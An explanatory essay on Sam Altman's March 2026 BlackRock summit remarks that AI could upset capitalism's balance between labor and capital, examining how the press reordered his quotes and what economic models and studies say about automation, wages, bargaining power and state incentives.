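# Sam Altman at BlackRock's 2026 Infrastructure Summit on AI and the Balance Between Labor and Capital

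## What Altman said at BlackRock's summit

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT. On March 11, 2026, he spoke for about half an hour at an infrastructure conference in Washington, D.C., hosted by the asset manager BlackRock. In the last two minutes, he said that capitalism has depended on something like a balance of power between labor and capital, and that this changes if people in many jobs find it hard to outwork a GPU. Shortly before that, he had said he did not think anyone knows what to do.

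Labor here means both the work people sell and the people who live mainly by selling it. Capital means both the machines, buildings, software and other assets used in production and the people who own them. Many people sell work and also own some capital, such as an electrician whose pension fund holds shares. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that does many calculations at once. It was first designed for computer graphics, and most AI systems now run on it. A GPU is capital because somebody owns it and earns money from it, so a person trying to outwork one is a worker competing directly with capital.

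OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. A nonprofit foundation still controls the business, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Since October 2025 the business has been a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must pursue a stated mission and consider people other than its shareholders. When that change took effect, the foundation held 26% of the shares, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the rest.

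### The summit and the interviewer

BlackRock ran the event with Global Infrastructure Partners (GIP), its infrastructure investment arm, and the news company Semafor. BlackRock's *2026 Infrastructure Summit*, the firm's own account of the day, puts the investment that American infrastructure needs at roughly $10 trillion, including for power, transport and data centers. In a press release of the same date, BlackRock (2026) quoted its chief executive, Larry Fink, as saying that this sum is needed by 2033. The release also announced Future Builders, a philanthropic program that will spend $100 million over five years to train and support 50,000 people in skilled trades such as electrical work and plumbing, an average of $2,000 a person.

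The summit was by invitation only. BlackRock listed 21 featured speakers, including three cabinet secretaries, five senators, the governor of Michigan, two union presidents, and executives from Chevron, UPS, Alphabet and Meta. Altman and Senator David McCormick of Pennsylvania both spoke about the public mood. McCormick said that people were scared about what AI would mean for their jobs, and that the industry and politicians had done a terrible job of talking about it. For its account of the summit, BlackRock chose a line of Altman's about the cost of infrastructure.

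Rev's timestamped transcript, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, identifies the person who questioned Altman only as "Interviewer". He uses "we" for both BlackRock and OpenAI, saying "We at BlackRock share that view" but also mentioning the AI that "we are developing at OpenAI" and remarking that "we're building our own chip." This fits Adebayo (Bayo) Ogunlesi, the head of GIP. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* and The Blaze's *Sam Altman tells BlackRock he wants AI on a meter* (2026) both name him as the interviewer. OpenAI (2025) announced on January 14, 2025 that he had joined its board, and described him as a senior managing director and board member at BlackRock. He was still on OpenAI's list of directors in June 2026.

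Altman was taking questions from Ogunlesi, an OpenAI director whose firm was hosting the event. OpenAI counts Ogunlesi as an independent director, which means roughly that he is not one of its managers. He still had a stake in the discussion of labor and capital, because he represented capital both at his firm and on OpenAI's board.

### The agreement with the building trades

That morning Altman had also made an agreement with Sean McGarvey, president of North America's Building Trades Unions (NABTU), an alliance of 14 construction unions with more than 3 million members in the United States and Canada. According to NABTU (2026), the two sides would help ensure that building AI infrastructure supports union careers and strengthens apprenticeships. They would also work together on labor standards, safety, public policy and "project entitlement", which means getting the permits and approvals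 that a building needs. The announcement did not specify wages or a number of jobs.

OpenAI's contribution was small. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, put it at $1.5 million over five years in Axios' *OpenAI bets on union labor to scale AI infrastructure* (2026). The unions and their contractors already spend $2.5 billion a year on training, so OpenAI's $300,000 a year adds about $1 for every $8,000 they spend.

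The unions stood to gain work. Lehane told Axios that OpenAI wanted 10 gigawatts of compute by 2030 and would need 20% more tradespeople than exist today to build it. (Compute is processing power, mostly from GPUs, and the industry often measures it by the electricity it draws.) On stage, Altman said the bottleneck is turbines one month and transformers or memory-chip factories another, but whenever he asks what would speed things up, the answer is more skilled trades workers.

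On April 20 the unions announced a labor agreement for a data center campus in Saline Township, Michigan, for Oracle and OpenAI to use. The campus would be the first built under the March memorandum and would employ more than 2,500 tradespeople and apprentices during construction, according to NABTU's *North America's Building Trades Unions Announce Data Center Agreement* (2026). The wider data center boom was already changing these unions. In May a union official in central Ohio told Fortune (2026) that data centers accounted for at least 40% of his members' hours, and an electricians' local in the Washington area put its share at half or more.

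These workers gain from AI because nobody can yet build a data center without them. Their gains are little evidence of how accountants or programmers will fare, and a construction job ends when the building is finished. The agreement was OpenAI's second formal partnership with a union, after one with the American Federation of Teachers in 2025 to train teachers in AI. According to Rev's transcript, Altman discussed it about fifteen minutes before he came to the balance between labor and capital.

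### The first twenty-four minutes

Rev's text starts partway through one of Altman's answers, but a summary of the talk, TeamDay's *Sam Altman*, covers the opening. Altman began by saying that AI models had in recent months crossed a threshold into "major economic utility", and that the term AGI (artificial general intelligence, loosely an AI as capable as a person across most work) "has ceased to have much meaning." He proposed two milestones in its place. The first is when more of the world's thinking capacity is inside data centers than outside them, perhaps in late 2028. The second is when a chief executive, a president or a Nobel-winning scientist can no longer do the job without relying heavily on AI.

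TeamDay's account is unreliable on some points. It names Larry Fink as the interviewer and wrongly says he sits on OpenAI's board. But it closely matches the transcript where the two overlap, and Lichtenberg's (2026) report for the business magazine Fortune, *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance*, has the same phrase about economic utility and the same date. Outlook Business reported that Altman had already given that date a month earlier, at the India AI Impact Summit. According to Digital Watch's summary of his speech there, *Keynote-Sam Altman*, he also predicted that machines would outperform people at many tasks and disrupt many current jobs, so the premise of the GPU remark was not new in March.

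Much of the rest was about money and machines, but labor came up repeatedly in passing. Altman said in the opening that new companies ask how much compute they can reserve and no longer talk about how many employees they need. In India he had met founders who wanted to go beyond the one-person company to a "zero person startup", in which a single prompt would produce the software, the customer support and the legal work.

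About three minutes into the transcript, Ogunlesi asked what OpenAI was spending its latest funding on. The company had just raised $110 billion, about four times as much as the largest public share offering in history, with Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank as strategic partners. Altman answered that infrastructure is enormously expensive and that a company must commit to it far in advance. He said OpenAI wanted to make intelligence "too cheap to meter" and to "flood the world with intelligence." He borrowed the first phrase from the energy industry and admitted that it had not quite worked out there.

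About 22 minutes in, Altman discussed who should make decisions about AI. He called himself a huge believer in capitalism and the rights of companies, but said AI was an exception because it would reshape society so deeply that the few firms developing it should not be the ones to decide. He said the matter "belongs to the will of the people working through the democratic process," with companies like his having "a real voice." He wished that process moved a little faster.

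### The closing exchange

The exchange that ended with labor and capital began when Ogunlesi asked where the United States was most vulnerable in the global AI race. Altman named fragile supply chains, slow adoption of AI at home, and the chance that the rest of the world would build on another country's chips and models.

Altman called AI's unpopularity a "headwind." He said AI was "not very popular in the US right now," that people blamed data centers for higher electricity prices, and that "almost every company that does layoffs is blaming AI," whether or not AI was the reason. (Critics call falsely blaming AI for layoffs "AI washing.") In context, his complaint was that a bad reputation slows adoption, and that the country could lose its economic lead as a result. In the same answer, he called AI an "incredible wealth fountain" and a chance to rewrite some of the rules of society that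 are not working.

Ogunlesi then suggested that AI could bring an immense gain in productivity. Altman agreed, but thought people would have to measure it differently. He could imagine life getting better and better while GDP, the total value of what a country produces, went "down and down" as prices fell. He said he did not know what it means "to live in a forever deflationary world."

Ogunlesi asked whether people were thinking about "these challenges and issues the right way". Altman said they were starting to. "If there was an easy consensus answer, we'd have done it by now," he said, and then added the sentence that made the headlines, "I don't think anyone knows what to do." He explained that the things "we've depended on for so long as a society" were all "coming into question at the same time."

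Next he recalled a quotation he had seen on the internet a few weeks before. It held that over centuries, perhaps millennia, people "have learned a lot about how to structure society to manage scarcity", and that "almost none of that helps us" in the sudden task of managing abundance. That would be a real change to how capitalism has worked, he said. Then:

- "Capitalism has also depended on somewhat of a power balance between labor and capital."
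- If it is "hard in many of our current jobs to outwork a GPU," he continued, "then that changes."
- He could see that time was up, but he had "a list of 10 things like that changing all at once."

He never read out the list. In his remaining half-minute, he said, "I'm not a long-term jobs doomer," and that people would find new things to do. He said he was certainly not a long-term doomer about capitalism either, and believed in it "very, very deeply." But he warned that the next few years would be "a painful adjustment," with "very intense and uncomfortable debates on the way there."

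Ogunlesi thanked Altman for a thoughtful discussion and proposed that they meet again in five years to see how things had gone, and Altman agreed. Altman had offered no remedy, and Ogunlesi had not asked for one or asked what OpenAI itself might do.

### How the reports rearranged it

Fortune published Lichtenberg's article the next morning. Later that week, the technology site Futurism published Wilkins's *Sam Altman Admits That AI Is Disrupting the Basic Fabric of Capitalism*, which quoted the talk via Fortune and argued that Altman admits painful truths he has no plan to act on. Both articles give the closing exchange in a different order from the transcript.

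| Remark | Time in Rev | Lichtenberg | Wilkins |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Too cheap to meter" | about 4:00 | After the labor and capital passage | After it, and placed "later" in the talk |
| Layoffs and electricity prices | after 26:29 | Near the start | Near the start |
| Falling GDP and prices | 27:46 to 28:42 | Near the end | Absent |
| "I don't think anyone knows what to do" | just after 28:52 | After the GPU remark | Joined to the GPU remark in one quotation |
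| Scarcity and abundance | 29:11 | Paraphrase | Brief paraphrase |
| Balance of power, GPU | before 29:56 | Before "anyone knows" | Before "anyone knows" |
| List of ten changes | before 29:56 | Absent | Absent |
| "Not a long-term jobs doomer" | 29:56 | Dated to December | Absent |
| "A painful adjustment" | after 29:56 | At the end | Absent |

The transcript is more reliable on the order of Altman's remarks, because its timestamps are continuous and each answer fits the question before it. The press is sometimes more reliable on individual words. Rev's transcript has "we have done it by now", where Lichtenberg's "we'd have" is clearly correct. Lichtenberg's article includes a note that Fortune's journalists used generative AI as a research tool and that an editor checked the facts. Nothing indicates that this use of AI changed the order of the quotations, and reporters have always rearranged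 quotations.

The changed order most affects the sentence about nobody knowing what to do. In the talk, Altman said it in answer to a broad question, right after a minute on prices and measuring GDP, and he immediately widened it to everything that society has long depended on. He brought in labor and capital afterward, with an "also", as one of ten examples. If the sentence comes after the GPU remark instead, it reads as a confession about workers losing to machines. That reading isn't exactly false, because he implicitly included the balance of power when he listed it among the things in question. But he was admitting to having no answer for a whole set of social arrangements changing together, which is a larger and vaguer admission. It leaves room for decent answers to some items on the list, including jobs.

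Moving the "too cheap to meter" remark is more misleading. Altman made it in reply to a question about funding, some 25 minutes before his remarks about workers. Wilkins wrote that Altman "drives this home later", which suggests that he voiced concern for workers and then went back to selling. Wilkins's wider charge doesn't depend on this detail, though he can't use it as support. His article also omits the agreement with the building trades, which is relevant to his statement that OpenAI has made "zero commitment to worker welfare."

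Altman used the "jobs doomer" line within half a minute of his warning in March, though he may well have used it in December too. By dating it to December, Lichtenberg made it sound like an old reassurance that the March warning had replaced.

The quotation about scarcity was misreported the most. Lichtenberg's paraphrase left out the claim that almost nothing people have learned will help. The website AI Productivity then printed a version of that paraphrase in quotation marks as Altman's own words. Altman had not said those words or claimed the idea as his own.

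Altman was also more guarded than the headlines. Lichtenberg's headline described him as admitting that AI "is killing" the balance between labor and capital, but his remark was conditional and applied to "many of our current jobs", not all of them. He said only "that changes" about the balance, without saying which side would gain, what the balance consisted of, or how a faster machine would tip it. Wilkins wrote that Altman had granted that AI lets business owners "radically erode worker power". That is the natural way to take the remark, since an employer who can buy a machine to do a job has less reason to pay a person for it.

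## What a balance of power between labor and capital is

Altman's phrase, a "power balance between labor and capital", can mean at least three things. The first is how an economy divides its income. The labor share is the part of national income that workers receive as wages and benefits, and most of the rest goes to owners of capital as profits, interest and rent. The second is bargaining power, the ability of one side to win a larger part of what the two produce together. This depends heavily on who can hold out longer when talks break down, and a firm with savings can usually go a month without output more easily than its workers can go a month without pay. The third is political power. Workers influence the state through votes, taxes and strikes, while owners do so through donations, lobbying and the threat to invest elsewhere.

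The labor share can fall without anyone losing bargaining power. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) modeled a perfectly competitive economy, where no worker or employer has bargaining power. They proved that for a given amount of capital per worker, wages are highest at one particular labor share. If the actual share is above that level, more automation lowers it but raises wages, just as 50% of $70 is more than 60% of $50. They estimated that the labor share was above that level in the United States and 11 other industrialized countries, and that its fall accounted for 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019.

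Bargaining power can also change a great deal while the labor share hardly moves. In a chapter reprinted in *The Essential Galbraith* (2001), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith wrote that American steelworkers in the early 1920s worked twelve hours a day and 72 hours a week, with a 24-hour shift every two weeks. Customers who disliked a steel mill's prices could buy elsewhere or do without steel, he wrote, but workers who disliked its wages normally could not move and had to have work. By the early 1950s, he argued, a strong union had ended the steel companies' power to treat workers so callously. Yet *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) puts the American labor share at around 60% for over a century, a period that spans this change.

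Retired people show that political power can exist without the other two. They earn no wages and cannot strike, but they vote in large numbers, and few politicians dare to cut their pensions.

Altman's remark fits bargaining power best, because whether a person can outwork a GPU matters to an employer deciding how much it is worth to keep that person.

### How a wage bargain works

Suppose a worker produces $100 an hour for a firm and could earn $20 an hour elsewhere. The $20 is her outside option, which is what she gets if she and the firm don't reach a deal. The firm has nobody else to do the work, so its outside option is zero. Together they gain $80 an hour from a deal, the $100 she produces minus the $20 she gives up. If they split that gain evenly, her wage is $60 an hour, her original $20 plus $40, and the firm keeps the other $40.

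Now suppose a machine can do the same work for $30 an hour. Without her, the firm could run the machine and keep $70, so its outside option has risen from zero to $70. The gain from hiring her is now $100 minus $20 minus $70, or $10. She gets half of that on top of her $20, so her wage is $25. The firm still hires her instead of running the machine, because she costs $5 less.

| Cost of the machine, per hour | Gain from hiring the worker | Wage | Firm keeps |
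|---|---|---|---|
| No machine | $80 | $60 | $40 |
| $60 | $40 | $40 | $60 |
| $30 | $10 | $25 | $75 |
| $22 | $2 | $21 | $79 |
| $15 | None | Job ends | $85 |

Once the machine costs less than $20, no wage suits both the worker and the firm. If the wage is low enough for the firm to prefer her to the machine, she would rather take the other job.

With an even split, the wage is halfway between the worker's outside option and the cost of the machine. The $100 no longer affects it. If she and the machine both became twice as productive and the machine still cost $30, she would still earn $25. Higher productivity would raise her wage only if it gave her an advantage over the machine. If she produced $110 an hour and the machine $100, she would earn $30. A GPU can therefore weaken a worker's position while she is still the better choice for the firm. In this example, the $30 machine has already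 cut her pay by more than half.

A union would raise her wage by much less with the machine than without it, because the machine leaves less gain to divide. If the union won her three-quarters of the gain instead of half, her wage would be $80 instead of $60 without the machine, but $27.50 instead of $25 with it.

The example assumes her outside option stays at $20, which is optimistic if other employers can buy the same machine. If that option fell to $10, her wage would fall to $20. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models a sharper version of this, in which AI gets better at coordinating large firms while people remain more skilled at the tasks themselves. At first, small firms staffed by people survive alongside the AI firms. Past a certain threshold, the AI firms can grow large enough to undercut the small firms, which disappear, and wages drop to the outside option. Even a small employer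 can keep wages above that level, so its closure can lower pay by more than its share of output suggests.

Without bargaining, the result would be a little different. *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) models wages set by markets, and in its model a worker whom AI can replace perfectly earns exactly the price of the AI. Here that would be $30, because rival employers would bid for her until she cost as much as the AI.

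### Evidence that the threat alone lowers pay

In *Automation Threat and Wage Bargaining*, Arnoud (2019) combined American survey data with an index of how easily machines could do each occupation's work. The threat of automation lowered wages even where firms had not adopted the technology, and it reduced the extra pay that comes with experience. The effect was larger where unions were stronger. The example suggests that this is because union members have more to lose, since the worker with the strong union loses $52.50 an hour and the other worker loses $35.

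The threat of automation may matter most during booms. In Leduc and Liu's (2024) model of the business cycle, the threat grows then, just when workers could otherwise ask for more. *Robots or Workers?*, which presents an earlier version of their model, offers this as one reason why American wages grew slowly after the Great Recession despite very low unemployment. The option to automate also helps workers in the model, because it makes a job opening more valuable to a firm, so firms create more openings.

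Byambasuren (2025) found in *Automation Threat and Labor Market Power* that the average German manufacturing employer paid workers 79 cents of each extra euro their work brought in. Byambasuren measured the threat of robots by region, because workers may fear robots their own employer has not bought. To separate cause from coincidence, Byambasuren predicted the threat in Germany from the spread of robots in other rich European countries. More exposure to robots gave employers more power over workers in routine jobs, specifically in parts of East Germany with weak unions.

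That is hard to reconcile with Arnoud's finding that strong unions make the effect larger, so the role of unions remains unsettled. One possible explanation is that German workers also have representatives on company boards and works councils, which may make a threat to automate less believable where labor is well organized. The two studies also measure different things, wages in one and the gap between wages and output in the other.

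*The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) is the closest match to the example for generative AI. It compares American occupations in industries such as finance and information before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. By 2025, median hourly pay in occupations highly exposed to AI (the 90th percentile) had fallen 4.9% relative to barely exposed ones (the 10th percentile), with no detectable change in employment. Starting pay had fallen nearly 11% by mid-2026. Junior workers of all ages lost the most.

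Workers in the exposed occupations also became less likely to go straight to another job. The rate fell by 2.8 percentage points, more than a quarter of its earlier level, and pay had less effect on whether they left. Azar and colleagues concluded that workers' outside options, the $20 in the example, had worsened and that employers had gained power. But many of these firms were already using AI, so the results cannot isolate the effect of a machine that stays idle.

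The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) reported almost the reverse in the same month, finding that the adjustment to AI has so far appeared mainly in employment and not in base pay. The difference may be partly due to whose pay the researchers measured. Azar and colleagues found their largest effects in the pay offered for new positions, which employers can change faster than the salaries of current employees. The Stanford researchers also described their results as patterns, not as estimates of what AI had caused.

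### Whether capitalism has depended on a balance

The best-known argument for something like Altman's premise is Galbraith's. In *American Capitalism* (1952), he argued that a few giant corporations had displaced much of the competition that, in the textbook view, keeps firms in check by letting rivals hire away underpaid workers. He thought the check now came from the other side of the market, and he called it countervailing power. Strong sellers give rise to strong buyers, for example, and strong employers give rise to unions. This power tends to develop by itself, because a powerful firm makes unusually large profits and the people who organize against it can win a share of them.

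Galbraith pointed out that the strongest American unions were in industries such as cars, steel and rubber, where the corporations were strongest. Farming had no significant union. Most farmers had no power over their workers and no extra profits to share. In California, where large farmers did have such power, farm workers kept trying to organize. He admitted that the theory did not explain every union, and that coal and clothing had unions for other reasons.

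This theory implies that a company earning huge profits from AI should eventually face an organized workforce, but Galbraith's account of retailers suggests why it might not. A chain such as Sears could force down a supplier's price because, as a last resort, it could produce the goods itself. An employer whose machines can do the job has the same leverage over its workers. Galbraith also thought that bargaining power depended on demand, so that even unorganized workers do well in a boom and even the strongest union loses ground in a slump. He did not expect the balance to last without political intervention. Bunk's *The Forgotten Economic Idea Democrats Need to Rediscover* quotes his prediction that American politics would increasingly center on whether to support people in weak bargaining positions.

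Another argument for the premise is that firms need customers, and most customers live on wages. Congress made this argument in the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which protected the right of most private-sector workers to organize. According to the act's text at the National Archives, unequal bargaining power worsens depressions "by depressing wage rates and the purchasing power of wage earners". Kulveit and colleagues put American consumer spending at around 70% of GDP.

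This gives firms as a group a good reason to want well-paid workers, but it is a poor reason for any single firm. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) explains that a firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps the whole saving, while all the firms that sold to her share the lost spending. If ten equal firms serve the same customers, each bears only a tenth of the damage from its own layoffs, so all ten may automate more than is good for them. Displaced workers then push wages down until people are almost as cheap as the AI and automation eventually no longer saves money, but by then the workers who still have jobs have little to spend.

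The long stability of the labor share is weak evidence for Altman's view of a balance of power. The economist Nicholas Kaldor listed this stability in 1961 among his "stylized facts", broad regularities that a theory of growth ought to explain. A steady share could result from two evenly matched sides, but technology and competition can also produce one without any bargaining, and other measures show the share falling in recent decades.

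Karl Marx held a view close to the opposite of Altman's. In *Capital* (1867), he argued that capitalism relies on an "industrial reserve army" of unemployed people, whose need for work discourages those with jobs from asking for more, and that new machines keep adding to this army. If he was right, the GPU continues an old pattern in which capitalism depends on labor's weakness. Some later Marxists criticized the idea of countervailing power. Vance (1954), in *The Counterfeit Concept of Countervailing Power*, placed Galbraith among economists who wanted above all to reassure society that it need not fear another severe depression.

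Employers have often had the upper hand in ordinary local labor markets too, because changing jobs is difficult. Under perfect competition, a firm that paid slightly less than its rivals would lose its whole workforce. In the American data of Azar and colleagues, when pay was 1% lower, the rate at which workers left was only about 2.3% higher. The missing 21 cents per euro in the German study are similar evidence of employers' power.

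Capitalism has also continued as unions have declined, though the decline may well have hurt workers. Unions represented about a third of American workers in the mid-1950s and represent about a tenth now. In Germany, industry-wide agreements covered 59% of employment in 2000 and 48% in 2011, according to Byambasuren. Quartz (2026), drawing on the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to unions, attributed the gap between American pay and productivity to four decades of eroding bargaining power.

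So Altman's premise holds up better if it means that labor and capital need each other, but it is wrong if it means that capitalism needs the two sides to be roughly equal. Galbraith's unions could win a share of profits because the mills could not run without steelworkers. Even Marx's reserve army of the unemployed makes each worker replaceable only by another worker, so employers still need somebody to do the work. A machine that could replace nearly all workers would remove that need, which employers have had in both the generous and the harsh periods of capitalism.

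### Why states look after people they need

Political power may rest partly on the same need. Kulveit and colleagues write that people keep an economy or a state working in their interest both by steering it deliberately, for instance by voting or boycotting, and by being needed to run it. States have needed people to work, pay taxes and fight, which gave even selfish rulers a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues argue that the need for an educated population helped turn South Korea and Taiwan from autocracies into democracies after about two generations.

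AI could weaken that reason in several ways. If machines do most of the work, a government can fund itself by taxing AI profits and loses little revenue by neglecting its schools. If AI also handles surveillance and weapons, the government needs fewer soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders, and it can stop protests before they grow. Companies that profit from AI can also spend more on influencing the law. People might still live comfortably on shares or state benefits and hold elections, but have less and less say. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, AI could weaken the democratic process that Altman wants to use to make decisions about AI.

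Their main historical comparison is with rentier states, which live largely on income from a resource such as oil instead of taxing their citizens. Political scientists sum up the result as "no representation without taxation". Some writers call the AI version the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse" that is supposed to afflict oil-rich countries. They extend the argument to companies. Technology firms gave programmers high salaries and free meals because programmers were scarce, and would have no reason to do so if AI wrote the code. Even jobs that people want done by humans could be at risk, they argue. Parents may still want human teachers, but a state that no longer profits from educated workers has less reason to pay for schools. One warning sign would be a change in where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in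 2022, whereas oil provides about 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

*Position* (2026) uses the comparison to argue for a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text in which AI companies measure and sell their output. It argues that governments should pass the tax soon, before they lose the incentive to care for citizens. One problem with this proposal is that a state relying on a token tax would itself depend on AI for revenue. The paper's claim that most citizens of Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is also overstated. Oman cut child deaths from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. Equatorial Guinea, with similar resource income per person in recent decades, still had 109. Both were autocracies, so oil money alone does not determine how a government treats its people.

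Resource wealth doesn't reliably prevent democracy either. In *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, Smith and Waldner acknowledge that most published research supports the idea that oil harms democracy, but argue that the pattern comes overwhelmingly from the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. The United States and Canada grew rich partly on natural resources and stayed democratic. Mexico and Indonesia, both major oil producers, became democracies at the end of the last century. Smith and Waldner suggest that oil may even have helped some new democracies last. Norway was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil, and it has since saved over $300,000 per citizen in a public fund.

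These cases, along with the pensions that democracies pay to millions of people who no longer work, are strong evidence against the idea that states must neglect people whose taxes they can do without. They are weaker evidence about a state that needs almost nobody's work. The United States always depended mainly on its workers, Norway still gets about 70% of its revenue from sources other than oil, and pensioners depend on younger people who have jobs and pay taxes. A state that replaces its citizens' taxes with oil revenue still needs people to guard its borders and run its ministries. Kulveit and colleagues describe machines that could provide the revenue and do that work too, but their forecast depends on AI reaching that point. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If AI gets that far, Norway's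 history suggests that it will matter a good deal whether strong democratic institutions are in place before the new wealth arrives.

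## Whether people lose out when machines do their work better

Altman went straight from machines that outwork people to a change in the balance between labor and capital. That step needs an argument, because machines have done some kinds of work better than people for centuries. Tractors pull plows better than farmhands and spreadsheets add numbers better than clerks, yet pay in countries that use both is far higher than it was before they had either.

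### What happens when a machine takes over a task

Economists usually approach this question with the task model, which Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed in the 2010s. In this model, production is a list of tasks, each done by the person or machine that can do it most cheaply. When a machine takes over a task, the people who did it lose that work. But the product also gets cheaper, so customers buy more of it or spend the savings elsewhere, which raises demand for the tasks that still need people. Over time, firms also create new tasks for people, as happened when the spread of cars created work for mechanics.

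Autor and Kausik showed that workers can earn more even as their share of income falls, but only if output grows enough. Workers are therefore most at risk from a machine only slightly cheaper than they are, because it displaces as many people as a far better machine would but adds much less to output. On the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's show in June 2026, the economist Philip Trammell called this outcome possible but unlikely for AI. He thought that AI good enough to automate many jobs would probably also make the economy grow very fast.

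Tadepalli (2026) points out in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI* that the effect on any one occupation depends on how its customers respond to lower prices. Suppose AI halves the labor needed to make a piece of software, and the price falls. If customers then buy three times as much, the industry needs 50% more workers, but if they buy only 20% more, it needs 40% fewer.

Whether people lose out also depends on which tasks the machine takes. Autor and Thompson (2026) argue in *Beyond Job Displacement* that AI will change the value of expertise, not simply remove jobs. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas summarizes two of their examples. Accounting software took over the simpler tasks of bookkeeping clerks, so the remaining work became more specialized, wages rose and fewer people qualified for it. Inventory systems took over the harder tasks of warehouse workers, so more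 people could do the job, employment grew and wages fell. So a GPU that outworks people at the hardest part of their job could leave them employed but worse paid.

New tasks are the main reason for optimism in the task model, but economists have been bad at foreseeing them. Around 1820, David Ricardo came to fear that machines would leave workers without jobs. Imas said on Patel's show that Ricardo was right about which jobs would go, but missed that people would have money left over to spend on other things, which created work for others. Workers can still lose out in the transition, and Imas noted that American telephone operators lost their jobs to automatic switching over about 20 years and mostly found other work at lower pay.

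Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, doubt that new occupations can protect people forever, because a new job usually recombines things people could already do. A prompt engineer, for example, decides what output she wants, writes an instruction, reads the result and judges whether to try again, all of which people could do before generative AI. If AI can do each of these things, it can also do any new job that combines them. That argument is strong for an AI that can do everything, but until then a new job still needs people if machines do even one part of it badly. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, likewise argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, though he expects future jobs to be radically different.

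### Whether machines need workers

How the economy divides its income depends on how easily machines can take the place of people. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, s. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines and firms respond by using 20% more machines per worker, s is 2. With only two inputs and a constant s, the division of income in a competitive economy follows a short formula:

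capital income ÷ labor income = c × (capital per worker)^((s − 1)/s)

Here c is a constant that depends on the technology in use. Suppose labor starts with 60% of income, so the ratio of capital income to labor income is two-thirds, and capital per worker then rises eightfold. If s is 1.5, the exponent is one-third. The cube root of 8 is 2, so the ratio doubles to four-thirds and labor's share falls to 3/7, or about 43%. If s is 0.5, the exponent is −1, so the ratio falls to an eighth of its old value, or one-twelfth, and labor's share rises to 12/13, or about 92%.

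| s | Labor share afterward | Wage, compared with before | Total capital income, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 92% | 2.4 times | 0.3 times |
| 1 | 60% | 2.3 times | 2.3 times |
| 1.5 | 43% | 2.0 times | 3.9 times |

When s is low, machines need people to run them. Machine owners end up with eight times as many machines but less income, because there are too few workers to use them all. Wages rise in every row, even where labor's share falls to 43%. In this formula, more capital never lowers pay. But pay can fall when machines take over tasks that only people could do before, which changes c and perhaps s as well.

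Most estimates of s are below 1. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a late-2025 essay by Trammell and Patel, cites a review by Knoblach and colleagues of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies. The review put s between 0.45 and 0.87 for the American economy as a whole. At those values, the eightfold increase would raise labor's share to between 67% and 95%. Labor's share hasn't risen like that, even though capital per worker has grown enormously, because technology has changed, which the formula doesn't allow for. Most inventions have saved labor, so each worker can make use of more capital than before.

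Computing used to fit this pattern too. Patel said on his show that the number of transistors in the world had grown at least a trillionfold while the share of the economy spent on computing fell. But he said that renting an H100, a GPU used for AI, cost more in 2026 than three years earlier, even though better chips had come out. He attributed the increase to better AI models, which make an hour on the chip more valuable.

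Trammell and Patel argue that past estimates of s are a poor guide to machines that can run without people. A third hammer is of little use to somebody with two hands, but robots that can build and operate other robots don't need people to use them. With such robots, s would exceed 1, and capital's share would rise toward 100% as machines multiplied. This could happen even if people still did some jobs, as long as every product had a machine-made alternative that customers considered a fairly close substitute.

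In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) accepts that AI could make it easy to substitute capital for labor and push capital's share up to perhaps 60% or 70%. He doubts that it would reach 100%, because capital would then have to grow without limit, and people would stop investing if the return fell too low. Rapid progress raises the return they need because it makes old machines obsolete. Trammell and Patel themselves cite an estimate that GPUs lose 30% of their value a year. If savers want a 5% return after that loss, a $100 GPU has to earn about $35 in a year, compared with $15 for a $100 machine that loses 10% a year.

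Albrecht is less convincing when he writes that labor would become worthless if machines were perfect substitutes for it. Anything that can perfectly replace a machine is worth as much as the machine, which is why the worker in the earlier bargaining example still earned a wage. The blogger Zvi, in *Dos Capital*, objects to non-economic assumptions, including an implicit one that the world will keep supporting humanity.

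Altman's claim depends more on which way labor's share of income moves than on where it ends up. If that share fell from 60% to 30% and stayed there, the division of income would have shifted far more than in the past century.

### Why firms might still hire the slower worker

A common reply to fears about AI is comparative advantage, Ricardo's principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose a GPU can produce 10 reports or handle 2 customer calls in an hour, while a person can write 1 report or handle 1 call. The GPU is better at both, but each call it handles takes time in which it could have produced 5 reports, while a person who takes a call could have written only 1.

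Now take a firm with one GPU and two employees, and two customers who want to call. If the GPU handles the calls, the employees write 2 reports. If the employees handle the calls, the GPU writes 10. The firm should keep its employees, and this remains true however much better the GPU gets, as long as GPU time is scarce enough to have a price. (The example leaves out the cost of managing people. If supervising an employee used more GPU time than she saved, no wage would be low enough.)

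Comparative advantage only sets a range for what the employee earns. A call can be worth between 1 and 5 reports, because below 1 people would rather write reports, and above 5 it makes sense to use GPUs for calls. Once there are enough GPUs to take some of the calls as well, a call is worth 5 reports, so the employee can trade an hour on the phone for 5 reports. That is five times what she could write herself in that hour, so the GPUs have made her better off.

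More GPUs will not raise her pay above 5 reports an hour, even if their number doubles ten times. But if better software lets a GPU handle 4 calls an hour instead of 2, her pay will halve to 2.5 reports, even though she works as well as ever. It cannot fall below 1 report, because she can write that herself in an hour, provided she needs nothing but her own time.

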